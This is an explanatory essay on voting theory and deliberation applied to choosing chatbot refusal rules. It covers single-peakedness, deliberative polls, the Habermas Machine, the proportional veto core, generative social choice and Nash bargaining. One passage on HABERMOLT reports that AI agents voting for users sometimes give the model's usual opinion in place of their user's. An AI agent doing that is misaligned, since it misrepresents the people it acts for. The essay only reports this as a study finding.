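| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four people | Strict | Intent | Lenient |
| Three people | Intent | Lenient | Strict |
| Two people | Lenient | Strict | Intent |

Strict beats Intent by six votes to three, Intent beats Lenient by seven to two, and Lenient beats Strict by five to four. This is a majority cycle, so whichever policy is chosen, a majority prefers another.

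The two people in the bottom row dislike Intent because they don't want a chatbot guessing at their motives, and they think a strict rule at least treats everyone alike. In the discussion, someone explains that under Intent the chatbot would refuse only if the user openly said something alarming, such as that the lock was on a neighbour's door. The two still like Lenient best, but they now prefer Intent to Strict. Intent now beats Strict five to four and still beats Lenient seven to two, so there is no longer a cycle.

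The nine rankings are now single-peaked, because they all fit a line from Strict through Intent to Lenient. With three options, this means that nobody ranks the middle one, Intent, last. Only two people changed their rankings, and both kept the same favourite.

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that majority voting always produces a stable winner when rankings are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, a result known as the median voter theorem. Suppose the nine people stand in a line from left to right, with the four who favour Strict first, then the three who favour Intent, then the two who favour Lenient. The fifth person is the median and favours Intent. That person and everyone to their right prefer Intent to any policy on its left, while that person and everyone to their left prefer it to any policy on its right. Both groups are majorities, so Intent beats every other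 policy. If a rule only has to handle single-peaked rankings, majority voting satisfies all of Arrow's other conditions.

Different voting rules can still give different results. If the nine people each voted only for their favourite, Strict would win with four votes. Single-peakedness therefore addresses Riker's complaint about instability better than his complaint about ambiguity.

Deliberation also helps with dishonest voting, but only if the ballot is designed for it. The two supporters of Lenient could hand in their old rankings and bring back the cycle. If the chair then held a vote between Strict and Intent, followed by one between the winner and Lenient, Lenient would win. The organisers can prevent this by asking each person only for their favourite point on the line and choosing the median. A supporter of Lenient is already to the right of the median, so a lie could only move the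 result left, further from what they want.

### What happened in deliberative polls

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested the idea on nine deliberative polls, the method that Taiwan and Meta later used for questions about AI. The polls covered 13 issues, with 132 to 343 people on each. Participants ranked three to five options before and after a weekend of deliberation.

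In a large group, at least one person's ranking will nearly always not fit the line. List and colleagues therefore measured proximity to single-peakedness, which is the largest share of participants whose rankings all fit the same line. In the chatbot example, this share rises from seven-ninths to one. If nobody ranks two options equally, the lowest possible share is 67% for three options, 33% for four and 13% for five.

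| Public attention to the issue before the poll | Issues | Average before | Average after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (Texas electricity policies, tax sharing among towns) | 7 | 48.6% | 62.7% | +14.1 |
| Moderate (goals for Texas electricity) | 3 | 30.8% | 42.4% | +11.6 |
| High (an airport, the Australian republic, the British monarchy) | 3 | 75.1% | 74.5% | −0.6 |
| All | 13 | 50.6% | 60.7% | +10.1 |

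The biggest rise, from 51.5% to 80.3%, came when residents of the New Haven area in Connecticut discussed whether their towns should share property-tax revenue. The four options ran from full local control to compulsory sharing, so they already had a natural order.

List and colleagues argue that people had already thought about the high-attention issues, so deliberation over the weekend had less to add. Their own figures only weakly support this. On their rescaled measure, where 0 is the lowest possible score and 1 is perfect single-peakedness, the high-attention issues started at about 0.27, only slightly above the low-attention ones at 0.23. Afterwards the low-attention issues had reached 0.44, while the high-attention ones were still at about 0.25 and had plenty of room to rise. Perhaps people's opinions about the monarchy were harder to change. The options may also have been harder to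 put on a line, since the Australian and British polls each offered two quite different departures from the status quo.

The effect was larger among participants who did well on factual questions at the end. Their proximity rose by 14.7 points on average, compared with 5.2 points for the others. On the three famous issues, proximity rose by 8.1 points among the better informed and fell by 10.6 among the rest. This is some evidence that learning matters, although people who know more may also differ in other ways.

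List and colleagues found that people's first choices became more concentrated on only four of the 13 issues, so the participants did not simply come to agree. In the tax-sharing discussion, concentration fell slightly even as single-peakedness rose by 29 points.

An experiment within the New Haven poll helps show that the discussion itself was responsible. Half the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half started with tax sharing. In each half, most or all of the rise on tax sharing came while that half was discussing it, so news coverage or reading at home is an unlikely explanation.

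But on all 13 issues, one option could beat or tie with every other in a majority vote both before and after the weekend, so there were no cycles at the top for discussion to remove. Discussion changed which option that was on eight issues. The polls therefore show that discussion can add structure to people's preferences, but they can't show whether it removes cycles at the top.

A high proximity score does not guarantee a stable winner either. Suppose that 49 people rank the policies Strict, Intent, Lenient; another 49 rank them Intent, Lenient, Strict; and two rank them Lenient, Strict, Intent. Proximity is 98%, yet the majorities form a cycle. This can happen only when two camps are almost equal in size. In simulations with 101 voters and three options, List and colleagues found that a stable winner became more likely as proximity rose.

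Cycles may be rare even without discussion. They become more common as the number of voters and options grows if every ranking is equally likely. But List calls this a "knife-edge" result, because in a large electorate even a slight tilt towards suitable rankings brings the probability of a cycle close to zero. Discussion may therefore be more useful for showing what people disagree about, and which policy would be a compromise, than for preventing cycles.

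### Can preferences become orderly without understanding?

People might reach single-peaked rankings because they understand the question better, because they copy politicians they trust, or because they just move towards whatever others say. Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, simulated the last of these, which does not require anyone to give a reason.

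A later paper on the same model, *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation* by Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, sets out the steps. Each simulated person starts with one of the 13 possible rankings of three options, chosen at random. They announce their rankings one after another. After each announcement, every listener moves to the ranking r′ that minimises

w × d(speaker, r′)² + (1 − w) × d(listener, r′)²,

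where d is the distance between two rankings and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight the listener gives the speaker. One of the measures of distance adds two points for each pair of options that the rankings put in opposite orders, and one point for each pair that only one of them ties.

Suppose the speaker ranks Strict first, Intent second and Lenient third, and the listener reverses the first two. If the listener keeps this ranking, the formula gives 4w. If the listener moves to a tie between Strict and Intent, it gives w + (1 − w) = 1. The listener therefore moves only if w is more than a quarter. Someone who gives others less weight than that won't move when the rankings differ on only one pair, however often they hear the other view.

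Rafiee Rad and Roy found that discussion tends to bring rankings closer to a pattern they call single-plateaued. It is slightly looser than single-peakedness because a person can have several equally good favourites next to each other on the line. This matters because when people may rank options equally, majority votes can be inconsistent even if everyone's rankings are single-peaked in the ordinary sense. But when people were strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tended to create inconsistent group preferences instead of removing them.

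An earlier simulation, *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model* (2007), supports the same conclusion. The simulated people listened only to others whose rankings were close to their own. Discussion markedly raised the chance of a consistent majority ranking when the limit on how far rankings could differ was wide enough, but left it unchanged when the limit was narrow.

Preferences can also become more orderly for a bad reason, such as people following the first speaker. In groups of 26 or more in the anchoring study, the first speaker's original ranking was at least as close as anyone else's to the group's final ranking in 35% to 37% of runs. For people who neither spoke first nor carried the most weight, the figure was about 8%. Single-plateauedness also increased more when the first speaker had more influence. An organiser who sees preferences becoming more orderly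 should therefore check whether people learned something or just followed whoever spoke first. Using many small groups with a random speaking order would at least stop one person from steering everyone.

Real participants do more than announce rankings. Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, built a model in which people also discuss where candidates stand on issues, and calibrated it with data from a deliberative experiment in the United States. In this model, too, discussion could reduce cycles and make preferences more single-peaked. The model fitted the data better when trust depended on people's ego than when it depended on their knowledge, so the best-informed participants may not be the most persuasive.

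List has also proved a theorem about discussion that closely resembles Arrow's. It treats discussion as a function that turns everyone's old rankings into new ones, and sets five conditions:

- it accepts every combination of rankings;
- everyone ends up with a proper ranking;
- unanimous agreement survives the discussion;
- people do not always ignore the rankings they started with;
- people's new views on two options depend only on the group's old views on those two.

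With three or more options, the only function that meets all five conditions is the one under which nobody ever changes their mind. But the last condition is unreasonable, so this result is less of a problem for deliberation. Hearing what somebody thinks about a third policy can be a good reason to reconsider the first two. As with Arrow's theorem, dropping this independence condition solves the logical problem but may let participants gain by misrepresenting their views during the discussion.

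### Who chooses the line?

According to List, Dryzek and List's explanation of how discussion creates structure has three steps. People first identify the dimension they disagree on, then agree on where each option lies along it, and finally choose a favourite position and like other options less the further they are from it. List and colleagues give energy as an example. People might realise that they are trading cost against the environment, and learn that coal is cheap and dirty, natural gas cleaner but more expensive, and wind power cleaner and more expensive still. They can then agree about what they disagree on, which researchers call meta-agreement.

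But people may have to choose between several dimensions, and the choice can determine the winner. Suppose the nine people discuss how far to trust a chatbot's own judgement, instead of how to balance safety against usefulness. Intent requires the most judgement, because the chatbot has to work out what the user wants. Strict requires some, because the chatbot has to decide what might be dangerous. Lenient requires the least, so Strict is now in the middle of the line.

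If everyone keeps the same favourite but their rankings fit this new line, the three supporters of Intent and the two supporters of Lenient all put Strict second. Strict then beats Intent by six to three and Lenient by seven to two. If Lenient were in the middle instead, it would beat Strict by five to four and Intent by six to three. So each of the three lines produces a different winner from the same first choices.

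A moderator who opens with a question about safety may therefore get a different result from one who opens with a question about trust. The group could vote on which dimension to use, but with three to choose from, that vote could also produce a cycle. The median voter theorem applies only after people have agreed on a dimension, so it can't help them choose one.

Ottonelli and Porello raise a different objection, arguing that meta-agreement demands much more than it seems to. Besides using the same word for a dimension, people must mean the same thing by it, agree on which value stands at the opposite end, and agree on the facts that determine where each option belongs. In their example, feminists, libertarians and conservatives all appeal to "gender equality" but mean very different things by it.

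The same could easily happen with chatbots. Participants who all want to prevent "harm" may mean different things by it, such as physical injury, offence or false information. They may also disagree about whether refusals prevent any harm, since a burglar could find the same instructions in a library. Someone who thinks refusals achieve nothing wouldn't place Strict at the safe end of the line.

Ottonelli and Porello add that meta-agreement turns differences into opposition, because it places everyone somewhere between two poles. It also makes people who rank the options differently look irrational, when they may just understand the question differently. These are good reasons for an organiser not to press a group into a single framing. They are weaker objections to the poll results, because Ottonelli and Porello accept that discussion may make preferences single-peaked in other ways. There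 is also usually a stable winner when preferences are only partly single-peaked, so a vote can succeed even if some participants never accept the common framing.

### Several dimensions, and reasons as well as choices

Some questions can't be reduced to a single dimension, however long people deliberate. Participants may care both about how often a chatbot refuses and about how fully it explains its refusals. Even if each person prefers policies closer to their own ideal on both counts, majority preferences can still form a cycle. The group could take the median on each question separately, but the resulting combination might be one that hardly anyone wants, as in the paradox of multiple elections.

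List replies that majority voting can work under weaker conditions than single-peakedness. One, from Amartya Sen, requires every set of three options to include one that nobody ranks first, nobody ranks second, or nobody ranks last. This condition doesn't require a common dimension. But it is harder to explain why discussion would produce such a pattern, which List suggests is why theorists of deliberation have concentrated on single-peakedness.

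The group faces another difficulty if it wants to agree on its reasons as well as its decision. Suppose the teacher, the nurse and the driver accept that a chatbot should refuse to explain lock-picking if and only if the explanation would help burglars and refusing would keep them from getting it. The teacher believes both claims, the nurse only the first, and the driver only the second. As in the earlier discursive dilemma about medical and legal advice, the majority views are inconsistent, because a majority accepts each claim but a majority opposes refusing.

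A group can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the claims and drawing the conclusion from the results, which means the chatbot refuses, or by voting only on the conclusion, which means it explains. List notes that voting on the claims fits better with deliberative democrats' emphasis on giving reasons. But people may disagree about which statements are reasons and which are conclusions, and whoever decides can influence the outcome. If the three had voted only on whether to refuse, without discussing their reasons, nobody would have noticed a problem.

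### How to test this on questions about AI

The 13 issues in the study by List and colleagues did not include AI, and List considers it an open question whether the effect extends to other subjects. Riker accepted that a shared view of the political dimension would guarantee consistent results, but he expected this only on "issues of minor importance". List and colleagues reply that an important issue may still have received little public attention. This is probably true of many detailed questions about chatbots, since most people have an opinion about AI but few have compared different rules for refusing requests.

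A researcher could use OpenAI's CoVal data to measure how much structure exists without discussion, by calculating the proximity score for each prompt and checking whether it is higher for some subjects than for others. The researcher would need to compare the scores with those from randomly shuffled rankings, because with only about 17 people per prompt and 12 possible lines for four answers, the best-fitting line will often look good by chance.

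The participants in CoVal did not talk to one another, so its data can't show the effect of discussion. Data from Meta's forum could, but participants there rated each proposal separately instead of ranking them. A researcher with the individual answers could convert the ratings into rankings wherever several proposals were real alternatives. Organisers of future forums could make the test much easier by asking both participants and the control group to rank three or four rival policies before and after the discussion.

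## What happens when an AI system writes the options?

In the abortion example, the nurse made progress by proposing an option that was not on the original list. A language model can draft new options for a group that never meets. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, does this. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in Britain on political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). The same method could draft a rule for chatbots.

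### From opinions to a group statement

The system works with small groups, usually of five people, and takes about 15 minutes per question:

1. Each participant privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 statements that the group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the 16 drafts.
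4. A voting method called the Schulze rule combines the predicted rankings, and the system keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has four statements.
5. The participants rank the four statements themselves, and the Schulze rule picks the winner again.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
7. The system uses the opinions, the critiques and the first winner to draft revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
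8. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The figure of 16 drafts comes from *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, so predicted votes eliminate 15 of every 16 drafts before anyone reads them. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues give 32 drafts as an example and call this step a "simulated election", in which the drafts are the candidates and the predicted rankings are the votes.

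### How the Schulze rule picks a winner

The Schulze rule starts with a majority vote on every pair of options. If one option beats all the others, it wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the rule also compares chains of victories, where each chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory. One option ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back.

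Before their discussion, the preferences of the nine people choosing a refusal policy formed a majority cycle: for each option, a majority preferred one of the others. Six people preferred Strict to Intent, seven preferred Intent to Lenient, and five preferred Lenient to Strict.

| Pair | Strongest chain from the first to the second | Strongest chain back |
|---|---|---|
| Strict and Intent | Direct: 6 | Through Lenient: the lower of 7 and 5, so 5 |
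| Intent and Lenient | Direct: 7 | Through Strict: the lower of 5 and 6, so 5 |
| Strict and Lenient | Through Intent: the lower of 6 and 7, so 6 | Direct: 5 |

The collective order is therefore Strict, Intent, Lenient, although a majority prefers Lenient to Strict.

Arrow's theorem applies to this step because the step turns individual rankings of rival texts into a collective ranking. The Schulze rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the collective order of two texts can depend on how people rank a third. After the discussion, the two supporters of Lenient moved Intent from last place to second. That ended the cycle and put Lenient above Strict in the collective order, even though nobody had changed how they ranked those two against each other.

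The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem also applies. In the original cycle, the three supporters of Intent get Strict, their last choice. If they pretend to like Lenient best, Lenient beats both rivals by five votes to four, and they get their second choice instead. Participants in the Habermas Machine could misreport their preferences in the same way when they rank the four statements. To influence the simulated election, they would have to write a misleading opinion and guess how it would affect the model's output.

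DeepMind chose the Schulze rule because copies of a statement do not split its vote. This matters because language models often produce near-copies. In the earlier five-person example, adding C, a near-copy of B, made B beat A under the Borda count. Under the Schulze rule, A wins with or without C because A beats both B and C by three votes to two.

### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues ran experiments with 5,734 people in total. To compare the machine with human mediators, they put 439 participants into 75 groups and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators were not professionals, but they received training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed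 them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length.

The human mediator submitted one statement, while the machine discarded most of its drafts after predicting how people would vote on them. In their later paper, the researchers report that this simulated election contributed more to the high endorsement than any other part of the system. The machine's success is therefore partly due to a voting procedure. Researchers could find out how much by letting human mediators write several drafts and running the same election on them.

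The human mediators also had no critique stage, so the 56% figure does not cover it. Tessler and colleagues tested that stage separately, with 1,692 participants in 349 groups. Participants preferred the revised statement to the first winner in 64% to 68% of choices. A further experiment with 245 people showed that the critiques improved the text, since participants ranked statements that took account of their critiques above statements from a version of the machine that was not given them.

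The researchers measured division by asking participants for their position before and after the session. Their index is the share of a group that agrees with a position minus the share that disagrees, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The index rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves it by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every fifth group. In the first of three samples, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

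In a comparison sample, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions instead of the machine's statements, and the index did not change. Tessler and colleagues call this an unmediated exchange of views, but the participants could not reply to one another. The result shows that the machine did more than expose people to other opinions, but the comparison does not test whether the machine reduces division more than a conversation would.

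The researchers also estimated how much the statements drew on minority opinions, by comparing the wording of statements and opinions along a line from "agree" to "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones, probably because people in the minority had more to criticise. Participants' own positions still tended to move towards the majority.

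In a separate test, 200 people chosen to be representative of the UK population discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. On five of them, opinions in different groups tended to move in the same direction. For example, the share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Opinions on Brexit did not change.

### A ranked vote with reasons attached

The Habermas Machine meets two of the four conditions for deliberation. Participants give reasons, and they can revise their views before the final vote. But they receive no balanced briefing, the machine does not check facts, and participants never reply to one another. Instead, they critique a statement written by the machine, and they see other people's reasons only if the machine includes them in a statement.

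Participants' reasons can still have more influence here than in Polis, because an objection can change the wording. But which wording is chosen depends on rankings, many of them predicted. The process is best described as a ranked vote on texts that participants' reasons helped shape.

The machine's name has prompted dispute about its relation to Habermas. Tessler and colleagues attribute to him the view that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, thinks AI can help deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a "generator of consensus" produces. As Zaghouani (2026) summarises the objection in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe holds that Habermas treated consensus as a precondition for the kind of discourse that should guide deliberation, and did not argue that people should organise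 deliberation to reach it.

If people agree after testing one another's arguments, their agreement is some evidence that the arguments are good. But a model trained to write statements that people endorse can get the same ratings by leaving out whatever the group would have argued about. For example, the teacher, the nurse and the driver might all endorse a statement that chatbots should treat abortion with care and respect, but a developer could not use it to decide whether a chatbot should decline to answer, summarise the arguments or give an opinion.

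Palomo Hernández adds in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that the design puts too much weight on agreement and reduces participants to writing and rating opinions in private. A language model also proposed the questions for the experiments, though the researchers gave it examples and vetted the results.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of where they still disagree. They also say that any real use of the machine should be part of a larger process. Zaghouani suggests requiring each draft to name a conflict the group has not resolved and letting participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them. These changes would partly meet Volpe's objection.

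*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents rank the options as well as write them. Each agent interviews its user, then writes opinions, proposes statements and ranks the statements on the user's behalf. The site picks the winner using the Schulze rule. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents. When someone adds a statement, the site places it in the middle of every agent's existing ranking until the agent revises it, so the winner can depend on positions that no user or agent chose.

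Users can correct their agents, but the agents' opinions resemble one another. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 for opinions based on an interview about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written without such an interview began with the same phrase. The comparison included only 33 interview-based opinions, but the pattern suggests that agents sometimes give the model's usual answer instead of their user's.

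### Can a majority impose a statement on a minority?

Tessler and colleagues found that minorities influenced the statements on average. Chooi and colleagues, in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, want a guarantee that holds for every group. They point out that the Schulze rule will override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority, which fits poorly with the aim of finding common ground.

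They propose a standard from the economist Hervé Moulin, the proportional veto core. It allows each group of voters to block a share of the options in proportion to its size. If n people vote on m statements, a group of t people can block a statement when they all prefer the same s statements to it, and

s/m > 1 − t/n.

A group with 30% of the voters can block a statement if its members agree that more than 70% of the statements are better. The core is the set of statements that no group can block.

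Suppose five people rank four statements:

| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | W | X | Y | Z |
| Two people | X | Y | Z | W |

The Schulze rule picks W, because W beats each rival by three votes to two. But the two people who rank W last can block it. They make up 40% of the group, so they need to prefer more than 60% of the statements to W, and they prefer 75%. All five people can block Y and Z, since they all prefer X. Only three people prefer anything to X, and they prefer only 25% of the statements to it, when they would need more than 40% to block it. So X is the only statement in the core.

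Moulin proved that the core contains at least one option when the number of options is finite. According to *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020), no other way of granting vetoes based on group size can rule out more options and still guarantee this.

The number of statements affects how much protection a lone dissenter gets. In a group of five, one person cannot block any statement if there are four, but can block the three they like least if there are 16. If the Habermas Machine used this standard and predicted people's rankings correctly, it would protect individuals better in the simulated election than in the real one.

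### Ninety-nine neutral statements and one insult

Chooi and colleagues give the example of a language model that usually writes a neutral summary but insults a minority in one draft out of 100. Suppose voters see no difference between the 99 neutral drafts, and 51% prefer the insulting one. The Schulze rule treats the neutral drafts as copies of a single option, so the insulting draft wins by 51% to 49%.

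Under the proportional veto core, the other 49% can block the insult because they prefer 99% of the drafts to it. Any group with that preference could block it if it had more than 1% of the voters. The 51% cannot block the neutral drafts, because they prefer only one draft in 100 to them.

This standard measures each group's power against everything the model might write, so copies of a draft matter, and so does the choice of model. If the model insulted the minority in 60% of its drafts, the 51% could block every neutral draft, and the 49% could no longer block the insults. Chooi and colleagues acknowledge that voters must find the distribution of drafts broadly acceptable. They suggest using a politically moderate model, or asking a model to write from the point of view of randomly chosen voters.

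The core's veto limits what people have to put up with, but it also protects objectors whether or not their objections are fair. For example, a group of 2% could block a rare statement that apologised to another minority if they all ranked it last.

### Finding a statement that nobody can block

A language model can write an almost unlimited number of statements, so nobody can check them all. Chooi and colleagues therefore allow a small margin, ε (epsilon). To block a statement, a group of t out of n participants must agree that a share of the possible statements greater than 1 − t/n + ε is better. With a margin of 0.1, a group of 30% must prefer more than 80% of the possible statements, instead of 70%.

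Chooi and colleagues' algorithm draws a large batch of statements from the model, picks a voter at random, and removes the statement that this voter likes least. It repeats this with another randomly chosen voter each time until one statement remains. With high probability, no group can block that statement once the margin is taken into account. The number of statements and questions grows roughly with 1/ε², regardless of population size, and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better.

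The guarantee would require people to read a great many statements. For a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula calls for about 10,800, and the first voter would have to pick the worst of them all. Comparing statements in pairs makes each question easier but requires many more of them. A batch of only 30 statements has a 95% chance of containing a suitable one, so the difficulty lies in identifying it. In practice, a model would have to predict most of the voters' answers, as in the Habermas Machine.

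The researchers also tried smaller samples in simulations. For each of six political topics, GPT-5-mini played 100 people with different backgrounds, wrote a statement for each, and ranked all 100 statements from each person's point of view. The researchers applied each voting rule to only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements, then calculated the smallest margin the winner needed so that no group among the full 100 could block it. The table gives the average margin for three topics in percentage points, and lower is better.

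| Rule | Abortion | Healthcare | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Borda count | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Schulze rule | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Instant runoff | 2.03 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Random choice | 6.09 | 0.82 | 1.08 |
| Most first places | 8.65 | 1.58 | 1.42 |

The Schulze rule did worse than the veto rule on all six topics, but the average margin it needed was only about one percentage point, even on abortion. The case against the Schulze rule therefore rests more on what could happen in an unlucky group than on its usual results. Choosing the statement with the most first-place rankings did worse than choosing one at random.

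Chooi and colleagues also asked a language model to write a common-ground statement without an election. This worked fairly well when the simulated voters were politically mixed. When they were all conservatives, the model's statements on abortion needed an average margin of 10.7 points even when it was given descriptions of the voters, and 27.8 points when it was given only the topic, compared with 0.13 for the veto rule. A common-ground statement written by a model may not suit the particular voters involved, which is a good reason to keep a vote in the process.

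Both the Schulze rule and Moulin's core need rankings, while Collective Constitutional AI collected approvals. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) shows that turning approvals into rankings by breaking ties at random can rule out options because of preferences that nobody expressed. The paper instead accounts for each voter's flexibility, the fraction of options they approve. In work on collective consent, Dong and colleagues propose an approval-weighted veto core, in which a minority's power to block an option depends on how many people approve of that option. This is a compromise between protecting minorities in proportion to their size and following majority support.

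### Several statements instead of one

Common ground is not always what an organiser needs. Generative Social Choice, one of the ten projects that OpenAI funded, produces a short list, or slate, of statements that represent different opinions. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, separate the mathematical guarantee from the language model that has to deliver it. They first assume that a model can answer two kinds of query perfectly:

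- A *discriminative query* asks how highly a given person would rate a given statement.
- A *generative query* asks for the statement that a given number of people in a group would rate most highly.

If 100 people need a slate of five statements, each statement should represent 20 of them. The process searches for the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible, so that at least 20 people like it. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who would rate it highest and sets them aside. It then repeats this with the remaining 80, and so on until everyone has a statement.

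The result satisfies *balanced justified representation*, which is related to the guarantee for fixed lists of statements. If 20 or more people would all rate some statement "mostly represents me" or higher, at least one of them must have been assigned a statement that they rate at that level or higher. The same holds for every other rating level.

To prove this, suppose 20 people would all rate some statement that highly, but each of them received a statement they rated lower. When the process set aside the first of the 20, the other 19 were still available. The generative query could have returned the statement they all liked, so the statement it did return had a 20th-highest rating at least as high. Everyone set aside in that round, including the first of the 20, gave their statement at least that rating, which contradicts the assumption.

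The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, whereas voters on Polis can only choose among the statements that people submitted. Arrow's theorem does not apply, because the process uses ratings and returns a slate instead of a ranking. But when the process picks the 20 people with the highest ratings, it compares levels of support between people, which assumes that "mostly" means the same to each of them. The rule that protects whoever likes an option least also compares levels.

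Real models answer the queries imperfectly. When Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 write for a large group, it produced "milquetoast" statements aimed at pleasing everyone. They got better results by giving it the opinions of a few like-minded people at a time, then using predicted ratings to choose among many drafts. In later tests on abortion, the newer GPT-4o's predictions of people's ratings were off by about 0.9 points on average on a seven-point scale, and it put pairs of ratings that differed in the right order 87% of the time. A follow-up paper with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), presents a practical version that needs only the length of the slate and some text about each person.

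### What the chatbot pilot produced

In November 2023, Fish and colleagues asked 100 US residents how far chatbots should adapt to individual users. Participants described their views in their own words and rated six example statements. The process used these responses to produce five new statements, each with a rule, a reason and an example. Four were about privacy or users' control over their data, and one said chatbots should avoid false or misleading information.

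A new sample of 100 people then rated the slate. Of these, 75 said a statement on it captured their opinion "perfectly", and another 18 said "mostly". These ratings came from people rather than from the model's predictions, but they depend on the subject, since few people would object to more privacy.

The four similar statements reflect what participants wrote. 72 of the first 100 had mentioned privacy, data security or user control without prompting from the organisers. But the slate had little space for anyone whose main concern was something else. On this question, a single statement about privacy would have satisfied most people, and a developer could put all five statements into the same constitution.

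The choice between one statement and several matters more when people disagree. If a third of the public agreed with the teacher, a third with the nurse and a third with the driver, a slate of three statements could express each position clearly. A developer would learn what people wanted but would still have to decide what the chatbot should do. The Habermas Machine would give the developer one text, which might contain a compromise such as the nurse's but might instead be vague enough for everyone to accept. An organiser could use both methods, starting with a slate to find out which positions people hold and then using the Habermas Machine to look for a rule they could all accept.

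With either method, real people can check the model's work by voting. Fish and colleagues suggest asking participants to vote on the finished slate as well as on existing comments. If the slate left a large group unrepresented, the organisers could run the process again or choose a representative slate from those comments. Participants would then be no worse off than with an ordinary vote on comments, even if the model was badly mistaken.

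## Does anyone bargain, and who can refuse the result?

Participants who vote on a finished slate can reject a model's wording, but they lack the power to refuse the result, which is central to negotiation, because they can't stop a developer from using other rules.

### Nash's bargaining solution

In 1950 John Nash imagined two parties who can reach any of several agreements if both consent. Each party attaches a number to every agreement and to the disagreement point, which is what it gets if the talks fail. Nash set four conditions for a reasonable outcome:

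- *Efficiency*: no other possible agreement is better for both parties.
- *Symmetry*: if the situation looks the same from both sides, both gain equally.
- *Scale invariance*: stretching or shifting one party's numbers does not change the outcome.
- *Independence*: if the parties would choose an agreement from a long list, they still choose it after somebody strikes other agreements off the list.

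He proved that only one rule meets all four. Among the agreements that leave neither party worse off than disagreement, it picks the one with the largest product

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the values of the agreement to the two parties and d₁ and d₂ are the values of disagreement.

We can prove this by rescaling the numbers so that disagreement is worth 0 to each party and the agreement with the largest product is worth 1 to each. Nash lets the parties agree on lotteries between agreements, so no agreement can be worth more than 2 in total. If one were, a lottery that mixed a little of it with (1, 1) would have a product above 1, the maximum. If the parties could have any pair of values that adds up to 2 or less, their situation would be symmetrical, so symmetry and efficiency would select (1, 1). By independence, (1, 1) is still the choice when the options are limited to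 the agreements that are actually possible.

Suppose the school system and the hospital chain from the first example want to buy a chatbot together and must agree on its rules. Agreement A is worth 8 to the school system and 3 to the hospital chain. Agreement B is worth 5 to each.

| Disagreement point | Product for A (8, 3) | Product for B (5, 5) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 8 × 3 = 24 | 5 × 5 = 25 | B |
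| (4, 0) | 4 × 3 = 12 | 1 × 5 = 5 | A |

In the second row, the school system has found another supplier, whose chatbot is worth 4 to it. Neither party has changed its opinion of A or B, but the school system has less to lose if the talks fail, so it gets the agreement it prefers. (With lotteries, the parties in the first row would do slightly better to give A five chances in 12, for a product of about 26. In the second row, A beats every lottery.)

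Economists often call Nash's fourth condition "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but it is not Arrow's condition of the same name. Nash's condition is about removing options from a list, while Arrow's requires that the ranking of two options depend only on how each party ranks those two. Nash's solution breaks Arrow's condition. If the school system valued A at 9 instead of 8, A would win the first row by 27 to 25, although both parties would still rank A and B as before. Arrow's theorem therefore does not rule out Nash's solution.

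Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to Nash's independence condition in 1975. Under Nash's rule, a party can lose out when new agreements that favour it become possible. Their alternative gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. With fallbacks of (0, 0), the school system could gain at most 8 and the hospital chain at most 5, and a lottery with a 48% chance of A gives each about 81% of its maximum. With fallbacks of (4, 0), the chance of A rises to 65%, so a better fallback helps under this rule too.

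### Is group-aware consensus a bargain?

Group-aware consensus, which multiplies a statement's agreement rates across opinion groups, closely resembles Nash's formula, though the works cited here do not make this comparison. If we treat each opinion group as a party, its agreement rate as the statement's value to it, and zero agreement as its disagreement point, then group-aware consensus is Nash's product, apart from Polis's adjustment for small numbers of votes.

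The resemblance is only in the arithmetic. Software formed the groups, so their members haven't chosen anyone to speak for them. A group's agreement rate also doesn't measure how much the group would gain from the statement.

GAC also ignores what each group would get if the process failed. Suppose Anthropic had to choose between two wordings of a principle on medical advice, and would otherwise keep its existing wording:

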